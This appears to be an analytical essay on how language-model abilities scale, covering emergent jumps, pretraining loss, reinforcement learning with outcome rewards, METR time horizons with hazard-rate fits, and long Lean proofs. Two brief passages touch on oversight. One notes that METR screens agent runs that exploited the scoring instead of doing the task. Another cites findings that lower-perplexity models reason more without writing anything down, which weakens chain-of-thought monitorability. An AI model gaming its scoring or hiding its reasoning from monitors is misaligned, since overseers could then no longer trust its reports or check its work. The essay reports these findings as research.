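When only fully correct answers count, accuracy stays near zero below 10 billion parameters and then rises steeply. On a test of 200 problems, the smallest model would most likely score zero. The number of wrong tokens, however, falls steadily as models grow, starting from the smallest.

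The jumps matter for training with an outcome reward, although this argument is sometimes taken to mean they don't, because an outcome reward is itself an all-or-nothing score. In the example, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one fully correct answer 0.5% of the time for the smallest model, 26% for the next and 90% for the one after that. The jump may not reflect a sudden change in what the model has learned, but it determines how often an algorithm that learns only from complete successes has anything to learn from.

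### Jumps that remain under other scores

The argument works best for answers that must match a long string exactly, such as the result of a multiplication, and less well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) tested models at intermediate points in pretraining on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and C-Eval, a similar collection in Chinese. It measured accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level.

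That rules out the simplest version of the artefact, but it doesn't show that anything inside the network changed abruptly. An exam question may take several steps that the model doesn't write out. If all of them have to be right, the probability of the correct letter could stay near chance until each step is fairly reliable, even when the score is smooth.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) provides a more convincing case. It trained addition models that differed in their random seed and tested them on longer sums. It scored each model by its largest loss on any single token, which changes smoothly if the losses do, but the models still fell into two clusters. A smooth law for the average model would therefore describe few individual models.

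Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, and found no emergence under most of its metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to their criterion for emergence. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, which is below the cutoff, even though the rise from 20% to 90% is hard to call smooth. The 2025 survey also lists tasks in which performance still jumps when the metric is changed, including modular arithmetic and transliteration into phonetic symbols.

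The metric argument probably explains much of the sudden improvement in multi-step reasoning that Wei and colleagues saw, since their models had to get a whole chain right. It doesn't explain why some models learn a general procedure for addition and others with the same design don't.

### What pretraining loss can and can't tell us

Du and colleagues proposed defining emergence by pretraining loss instead of model size. A small model trained on more text can reach the same loss as a larger one, so a threshold of 100 billion parameters in 2022 need not apply to later models.

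In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published losses for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On a held-out part of OpenAI's codebase, log-perplexity (the average loss per token) was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki writes that GPT-4 could use a chain of thought productively, and that this motivated OpenAI to train the ability directly, which led to the reasoning models.

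These losses don't measure per-step accuracy. Assuming natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 raises the typical probability of the next token from 37% to 40%. No long chain of reasoning could succeed at that error rate, but most of the remaining loss comes from choices that don't affect correctness, such as a variable's name. A small change in average loss could include a large change in the loss on the few tokens that decide whether a step is right. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which loss.

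OpenAI's losses then fell very little for years. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 therefore appeared while loss was falling slowly.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the losses with an index of general capability that Anthropic uses internally. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures for OpenAI's models:

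| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index at nearly the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points below it. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) also had almost equal losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. This is good evidence that training after pretraining produced most of the gain in this period. Zvi Mowshowitz draws the same conclusion about OpenAI in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

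The comparison has some problems. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the graph may not correct for this. The held-out dataset is also small. And since it consists of OpenAI's code, a developer could add a lot of worked mathematics to the pretraining text without much effect on this loss. So although the flat loss means the models didn't get much better at predicting this code, the base models may still have changed.

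Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that OpenAI models with lower base-model perplexity, and so lower loss, are better at reasoning without writing anything down, which matters for long chains. Some architecture changes also help. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and this ability.

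A model that does more work in a single pass may need fewer written steps. Suppose a task takes 100 operations. If the model writes each one as a step, it needs 99.3% accuracy per step to succeed half the time. If it can do four operations per step, the chain has 25 steps, and 97.3% accuracy per step is enough. Whether this helps depends on how accurate the bigger steps are. Comparisons of models from different years should therefore not treat a step as a fixed unit.

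### Qwen, Llama and the habit of checking

The content of a model's pretraining text might determine how well it responds to reinforcement learning, if size and loss don't. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) compared two base models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both learned to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

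The researchers trained both models for 250 updates with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, using four attempts per problem. The models started with similarly low scores. After about 30 updates, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini look for four habits in the models' answers:

- **Verification:** checking an intermediate result.
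- **Backtracking:** giving up an approach that isn't working.
- **Subgoal setting:** dividing the problem into smaller ones.
- **Backward chaining:** working from the target back to the given numbers.

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four habits far more often than the small Llama did. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than 20 times as large. The larger Llama generally showed these habits more often than the small one, but it still rarely backtracked. So size helped somewhat, but the difference between model families mattered more.

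This could still have been a coincidence, because Qwen and Llama differ in many ways. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed these habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or outperformed Qwen. When the examples instead contained empty reasoning or meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at 30% to 35%, so longer responses alone weren't enough.

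In the most informative control, every example showed the right reasoning habits but had a wrong answer. Llama improved just as much as it did with correct examples, so it must have learned something about how to search rather than copied correct solutions.

Gandhi and colleagues also pretrained Llama further on OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, using pages they had selected and adapted to emphasize the four habits. After this pretraining, Llama matched Qwen's improvement under reinforcement learning. This is the best evidence I know of that, at a fixed model size, the content of the training text can determine whether outcome rewards work well.

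Countdown favours these habits, though, because a player can check any attempt with a little arithmetic and start again after any error without losing anything.

The habits also don't have to be common beforehand. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) gives three examples in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct checked its work, corrected itself or backtracked after PPO training, without earlier fine-tuning on such behaviour. That model was larger and had already been through chat training, and three examples don't show how often the behaviour occurred. But they suggest that a Llama model can acquire the habits from rewards in some conditions. Gandhi and colleagues call the habits "necessary", which is probably too strong.

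### Distillation and how small a reasoning model can be

Priming Llama with Claude's solutions is a small-scale example of distillation, in which a model trains on the output of a stronger one. DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning in its original R1 report. It trained Qwen2.5-32B with outcome rewards for more than 10,000 updates, and the model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. Fine-tuning the same base model on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 brought it to 72.6%.

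The 32-billion-parameter network could evidently reason much better than it had learned to by itself. In terms of the three senses of "feasible", it was limited by learning rather than by representation or execution. Distillation avoids this limit because the student doesn't have to find the right answers itself.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the compute counted for distillation leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation also can't explain how it became possible to train the first strong reasoner.

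Reasoning models can be small. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model solved 28.9% of AIME 2024 problems with 1.5 billion parameters, roughly a seventieth of the size at which Wei and colleagues first saw chains of thought help. Models for narrow tasks can be even smaller. Zhang and colleagues trained models with only 100 million parameters on artificial word problems. The minimum size depends on the range of tasks, because a model that has to handle many subjects has to store much more than the steps of one procedure.

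Larger models still learn more efficiently from reinforcement learning. A later update to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that a large mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, used one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to match and then pass a model with 8 billion parameters.

### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

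That result comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how accuracy grows with training. They fitted this curve to the pass rate R on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ).

C is the compute spent so far, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 1, the model has made 9% of its gain at a tenth of M, 50% at M and 91% at ten times M. With compute on a logarithmic scale, the curve looks like a slow start, a rapid rise and a plateau, although the same formula holds throughout.

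The curve predicts well for stable training recipes. In the longest run, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model and extrapolated to 100,000. The results stayed close to the prediction.

Khatri and colleagues then changed one part of the recipe at a time. Some changes raised the ceiling and others mainly affected speed:

| Change | Main effect |
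|---|---|
| Different loss function (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | Higher ceiling |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Higher ceiling, from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Larger batches or longer outputs | Higher ceiling, slower at first |
| Larger model | Higher ceiling for less compute |
| Sampling and training at the same time | Faster |
| Ordering the problems, normalizing the advantages | Mostly speed |

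One program generates the attempts and another trains on them, and small rounding differences lead the two to assign different probabilities to the same token. The training algorithm depends on the ratio of these probabilities, so the mismatch distorts the updates and can cause a plateau. When an experiment finds that outcome rewards stop helping at some level, the limit may therefore come from the software rather than the model.

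A training recipe that improves faster can still have a lower performance ceiling, so it may lead after a short run and end up behind. Researchers using small experiments can therefore pick the wrong method unless they estimate both speed and ceiling.

Their finding on the order of problems seems to conflict with the results on constructed tasks, where an unsuitable mixture could stop learning completely. I think the results differ because the models started with different abilities. A curriculum is decisive when the model almost never solves the hard problems, but the order matters less if it already solves many of the training problems, as a model with a steadily rising pass rate must.

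The fits also leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, because including them made the curves unstable. This is sensible for forecasting, but it removes the period in which a threshold for learning would show, so the curve gives little information about when training starts to work. The curve also holds only for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so the ceiling of 0.61 is not a limit on what reinforcement learning could do with harder problems or a better base model. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) extends this research to the compute spent on sampling attempts.

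Developers have quickly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning. According to Khatri and colleagues, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, only 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

Training compute is not the only factor, however. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. In the same article, another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. This evidence covers one company in 2026 and doesn't separate algorithms for pretraining from those for reinforcement learning, so it can't settle what happened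 in 2024.

### Why outcome rewards took off in 2024 and 2025

Training on problems with checkable answers wasn't a new idea. Gandhi and colleagues cite versions from 2022 onwards and note that the older methods stopped improving after a few rounds. There are at least five explanations for why it later worked so much better, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
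| Steps became reliable enough | Models with similar starting success respond similarly to the same training |
| Pretraining text contained more worked solutions | Changing the text changes the response, even at a fixed model size |
| Models could write longer answers | Progress slows at the length limit and picks up when developers raise it |
| Algorithms improved | Older algorithms fail on the same base models |
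| Developers spent more compute | Short runs fail where longer runs on the same model succeed |

In the Countdown experiment, Qwen and Llama models of the same size started with similar scores and were trained with the same algorithm for the same number of updates, but only Qwen improved greatly. This is evidence against the simple form of the reliability account and for the account based on pretraining text. Qwen improved after 250 updates of PPO, a 2017 algorithm, and the researchers saw similar performance with other algorithms. A suitable base model could therefore start improving without a new algorithm or an enormous amount of training compute.

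A defender of the reliability account could answer that checking and backtracking are a form of reliability, since they lower the effective error rate. I think this is right, but it changes the account, because the relevant quantity is then accuracy after the model has corrected its mistakes. A model can improve that accuracy by learning the habit of checking and backtracking, and a test of single steps wouldn't measure it.

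The release dates are also hard to explain by a simple threshold alone. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and its loss was already close to that of o1, which appeared 18 months later. If GPT-4's steps were reliable enough to make the training work, something else has to explain the delay. Pachocki's account suggests that OpenAI noticed GPT-4 could use written reasoning well and then had to work out how to train that ability. A threshold could have made the training possible without determining when anyone would do it.

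Longer answers seem to affect how much a model improves during training more than whether it improves at all. R1-Zero improved sharply when DeepSeek doubled its length limit, and longer outputs raised the ceiling on performance in the scaling experiments. But R1-Zero was already improving under the shorter limit, and models have learned to solve Countdown and chains of school problems with far shorter answers.

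Compute has a similar role. Between o1 and o3, reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold while pretraining loss hardly changed. Anthropic's index rose by 6.5 points, after rising by 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1. The later rise is consistent with more training bringing further gains, although OpenAI probably changed other things as well. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used little compute compared with pretraining, which also suggests that developers had enough compute for such a run earlier.

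The effect of better algorithms is the hardest to assess. The early methods that stalled also used older base models, so either the algorithm or the model could have caused the failure. Some of these methods may also have failed for reasons nobody noticed at the time, since a rounding error can lower final accuracy by nine points.

A more direct test would be to apply the same modern training recipe to base models from each year since 2020. If older models lacked only better algorithms or more compute, they should improve greatly. If they lacked reliability, improvement should begin at about the same starting accuracy regardless of pretraining text. If they lacked exposure to worked solutions, continuing an old model's pretraining on such text should be enough to make it improve under the recipe, as it was for Llama on Countdown.

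## Success of frontier systems on long tasks

Researchers can't count the steps in debugging a program or setting up a training run, as they can in a puzzle or a sum, where they can also see which step went wrong. They usually measure such long tasks by how much time a person needs to do them. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

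METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced this measure in March 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, and that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

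A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth each year, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had already estimated tenfold growth and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

### How METR measures the horizon

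METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR determines the length of tasks in its earlier set. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. These professionals have about five years of experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks, METR has no reliable timings, so it uses expert estimates.

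An agent then attempts every task, normally six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers look for runs that exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. Finally, METR fits a curve to the success rates:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)ᵝ).

Here t is the length of the task, T₅₀ is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If T₅₀ is two hours and β is 1, the curve gives 67% success on one-hour tasks, 33% on four-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%, which is half an hour in this example.

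The horizon describes how difficult a task is rather than how long an agent works on it, and agents typically finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. METR wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems.

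Estimates of the longest time horizons are the least certain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The earlier task set contained few very long tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks, so comparing it directly with older results would be misleading.

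### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

If every minute of a task carried the same risk of a fatal error, success would fall exponentially with length, as in the pⁿ formula. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this as the simplest explanation of METR's data. The chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given success so far, is the hazard rate. If it is constant, then

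success = 2^(−t/T₅₀),

and the 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive element. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of all two-day tasks.

Under this model, one measured horizon is enough to predict all the others. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord also drew exponential curves over the data for six agents and judged by eye, without a formal test, that they fitted roughly as well as METR's curves, which have an extra parameter.

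The model also gives a rough estimate of accuracy per step. If a step is one minute of human work, a 27-hour task has 1,620 steps, and a 50% success rate implies about one fatal error in 2,300 steps. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same calculation gives one fatal error in 85 steps.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard rate would predict about 0.4% at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. They may have been better than agents at repairing errors. The curve also combined people of different abilities, which would by itself make success fall more slowly.

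Hamilton (2026) tested the idea with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines or patients survive:

success = exp(−(λt)ᵏ).

The parameter λ sets the overall failure rate, and k sets how the hazard rate changes with length. The hazard rate is constant when k is 1, rises when k is above 1, as it does for machines that wear out, and falls when k is below 1. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model and about 0.37 for people.

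To find the horizon at success rate s, set the formula equal to s and divide by the same expression at 50%:

Tₛ / T₅₀ = (ln s / ln 0.5)^(1/k).

For a 99% success rate, ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 is about 0.0145. With k = 0.6, raising this to the power 1/k = 1.67 gives about 0.00086, or 1/1,160. The high-reliability horizons depend strongly on k, as the table shows. The last row uses METR's curve with β = 1, which matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two measured horizons almost exactly.

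| Curve | 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | 99% horizon if the 50% horizon is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 1/3.1 | 1/6.6 | 1/69 | 23 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 1/3.5 | 1/8.1 | 1/110 | 15 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1/6.6 | 1/23 | 1/1,160 | 84 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 | 1/21 | 1/163 | 1/93,000 | 1 second |
| METR's curve, β = 1 | 1/4 | 1/9 | 1/99 | 16 minutes |

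The row for k = 0.37 shows why the extrapolations should not be taken literally. It implies that skilled people fail 1% of tasks that take a second, which is surely false, so the human curve must have a different shape at short lengths.

*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, February 2026) accepted Hamilton's result because k was significantly below 1 for every model. Ord estimates k at around 0.6, while Hamilton gives 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models. This matters little near the 50% horizon, but it changes the 99% horizon tenfold. Neither found that k changed much as models improved, though better models failed less often at every task length.

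Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, an early 2026 model, as four hours. The model's 50% horizon was about 16 hours, at the edge of what METR could measure. Both horizons had grown about sixteenfold since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the 80% horizon was still about a quarter of the 50% horizon.

METR's curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve. Each fitted better for 7 of Hamilton's 14 models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured METR's. But Ord notes that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as METR's. He leans towards the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

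Reliable performance may therefore lag well behind the 50% horizon. If horizons at every success rate keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon in about 22 months under a constant hazard rate, or in about three years with k = 0.6.

### How a declining hazard rate can arise without recovery

Hamilton suggests that the declining hazard rate is good news because agents seem to overcome problems as they go. METR's data can't show this directly. Survival studies usually record when each patient died or machine broke, but METR records whether an agent completed a task of a given length. The curve therefore compares short tasks with different, longer tasks, and nobody has used it to measure how an agent's risk of failure changes between the first and fourth hour of the same task.

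A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard rate within each task is constant, and the agent never repairs a fatal error.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Constant hazard with the same 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
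| 1 hour | 96% | 50% | 73% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 92% | 25% | 58% | 63% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 40% |
| 8 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 16% |
| 16 hours | 50% | about 0 | 25% | 3% |

The hard tasks lower the average success rate at short lengths, but the average then falls slowly because nearly all successes at long lengths come from the easy tasks. A Weibull curve through the first and last rows would have k of about 0.53, close to the estimates for real agents. Ord described this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

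There is good evidence that real tasks differ in this way. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If success depended only on length, with a constant hazard rate, six attempts at a task of this length would all have the same result only 3% to 7% of the time, rather than the observed two-thirds or so.

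Errors in the human times would also flatten the curve. Suppose every task had a half-life of four hours, but half of the listed times were too long by a factor of four and the other half were too short by the same factor. The overall success rates would be exactly those in the table. Errors this large are probably uncommon in METR's data, but smaller errors also flatten the curve to a lesser degree.

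Agents may also recover from errors, while self-conditioning makes later errors more likely. The fitted k combines all of these effects, so it can't separate them. A better test would place checkpoints inside long tasks and record when each error happened and whether the agent fixed it. Without such records, repeated attempts at the same task can show that tasks differ in difficulty, but not why an agent succeeds.

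### Success on OpenAI's own research

Companies have begun to publish success rates for work that their employees actually give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Constant-hazard prediction for October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | about 21% |

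If tasks in the second group are twice as long as those in the first, a constant hazard rate predicts a success rate of 46% squared, or about 21%, for October. The same calculation for March gives about 5%, compared with the 13% that OpenAI found. In both months, success fell much more slowly than predicted. If the groups differed only in length, a Weibull curve would need k of about 0.44 in October and 0.47 in March to match these results.

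However, the task groups may differ in more than length. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for model-serving systems. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

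A change in the mix of tasks could produce the whole drop from 46% to 35%. Suppose that agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, regardless of length. A group with 39% monitoring tasks would have a success rate of 46%, and one with 19% would have 35%. Alternatively, the group of longer tasks might contain more monitoring, since watching a training run can take many hours without being difficult. The higher success rate on monitoring would then hide a steep decline within each kind of task.

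A constant hazard rate would fit both October figures if tasks in the longer group were on average only about 1.35 times as long as those in the shorter group. This could happen if most tasks took close to four hours, but that seems unlikely for such a broad collection of work.

Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and they may keep a long task for themselves unless they expect the agent to succeed, which would raise the success rate on long tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. But if researchers gave agents harder tasks of the same length as the agents became more capable, the figures would understate the progress.

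An earlier OpenAI report, from September, explains in more detail how the company makes such estimates. An AI classifier judged whether sessions succeeded, and the analysis excluded uncertain cases. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. A person who notices a mistake and redirects the agent can make a long chain succeed even if the agent rarely repairs its own mistakes. The November figures are more useful here because they count tasks that agents completed alone.

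### The gap between benchmarks and company work

Naam argues that charts of time horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's 80% horizon with a general capability index gives estimates 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one.

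These figures fit a declining hazard rate. If the hazard rate were constant, agents that succeeded at 46% of three-hour tasks would have an 80% horizon of about 52 minutes, not 16. Agents at OpenAI therefore fail more often on short tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict from their results on long ones.

A small share of impossible tasks could explain some of this. Suppose an agent has a half-life of three hours on tasks it can solve, but one task in ten is impossible because the request is unclear or a tool is broken. Its 50% horizon falls only from 3 hours to 2.5, while its 80% horizon falls from 58 minutes to 31. If even 2% of tasks were impossible, the agent could not reach 99% success at any task length.

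At 50% success, the gap is also smaller than Naam's comparison suggests. OpenAI's October results imply a horizon of roughly two and a half hours for its own research, about a tenth of the 27 hours METR reports for the best public models. METR's timings come from people new to each project, and as Naam acknowledges, an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. This difference in familiarity could therefore explain most of the gap at 50%, but probably not all of a 33-fold gap at 80%.

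Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. This is a more serious challenge, because a fixed difference in how people are timed would change the horizon's level but not its growth rate. But a few months of data are weak evidence of a trend, especially since the delegated tasks were also changing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found lower success on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, and that experts disagree about how to interpret the difference.

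### Other criticisms of the time horizon

Human time is only a rough measure of difficulty for a machine. Ord notes that rote mathematics can take a person a very long time but a computer almost none, while AI models still fail to solve some simple spatial puzzles that take people seconds. Hamilton adds that longer tasks in METR's data also tend to be harder, so nobody can tell from the curve whether agents fail because a task has more steps or because the steps are more difficult. This is probably the most important limitation for the question of compounding errors.

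METR replies that the horizon applies to the kinds of tasks it tested. It has found similar exponential growth in other domains, but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human timings came from a small, unrepresentative group. If everyone in the group was too slow by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that grow with task length would distort the doubling time too. If every tenfold increase in true task length appeared as a sixteenfold increase in listed length, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would correspond to a true one of about 4.3 months. Such errors are plausible because, as Cotra notes, METR more often has to estimate the human times for its longest tasks.

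Witkin also criticizes the tasks as unrealistic. A program has to be able to score them, which excludes most work that calls for judgement. The tasks don't involve other agents, and they rarely limit resources or punish mistakes. An agent's horizon would be shorter in a job where it couldn't recover from some errors.

METR listed these differences in its original paper. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later that they did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works best where a program can check the result. METR's tasks may therefore measure progress in the area where this training helps most.

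The November update added tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 nevertheless reached a level METR called "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Agents are also improving at such work, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks without clear answers to remain hard to establish.

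A 50% success rate is also too low for many purposes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls it "a low bar" and points out that there are no measurements at 95% or 99%. METR answers that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, so it expects higher success rates to follow the same trend. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 212 and 213 days respectively, with a margin of error of about 40 days. This supports a similar rate of growth at 99%, but doesn't show how long the 99% horizon is now.

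Measuring that horizon would be difficult. If an agent fails one of 100 independent tasks, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%. METR would need many more tasks, and they would have to be so short that designing them and timing people accurately would be hard. A few broken tasks could also spoil the result. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the two fitted curves at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

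Marcus also argues that much of the recent progress probably came from tools around the model, such as programs that run code and check results. METR tests a model together with software that gives it tools and manages its work. A longer horizon could therefore come from the whole system getting better at catching errors, even if the model makes as many per step as before.

### Long proofs that a computer can check

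The best evidence that AI systems can complete very long chains of reasoning comes from mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every inference. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, the proof originally had 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic later used Claude to shorten it to 76,000.

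If each line were a step, and one wrong line ruined the proof, a system that wrote 76,000 lines without checking would need an error rate below about 1 in 110,000 to succeed half the time. For 17.4 million lines, the rate would have to be below 1 in 25 million. No known measurement of a language model comes close to this accuracy over such varied steps.

A proof checker makes such accuracy unnecessary. When Lean rejects a line, the system can discard it and try another. Lean catches essentially every invalid inference, compared with the 90% or 99% assumed in the earlier calculations. The system still needs to find a valid step often enough, and its steps have to lead towards the theorem. Lean can't detect that a correct lemma is useless or that an approach is a dead end.

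The number of lines is also a poor measure of how much reasoning the proof required, since Anthropic could remove 99.6% of them. Many lines in a formal proof are routine calculations, while the important ideas may take only a few. Even so, 76,000 lines that have to fit together exactly are strong evidence that compounding errors don't make long chains of reasoning impossible for language models.

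The proof doesn't show how reliable the system was on a single attempt. It contains no record of rejected lines, abandoned approaches or help from the human author, and success on one problem doesn't show how many others the system failed to solve. If a company made 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, it would have a 63% chance of finding at least one proof. That success rate may be good enough for a theorem, because the checker can pick out a correct proof from the failures. Most research work at OpenAI has no such checker, so someone has to find out which results are wrong.
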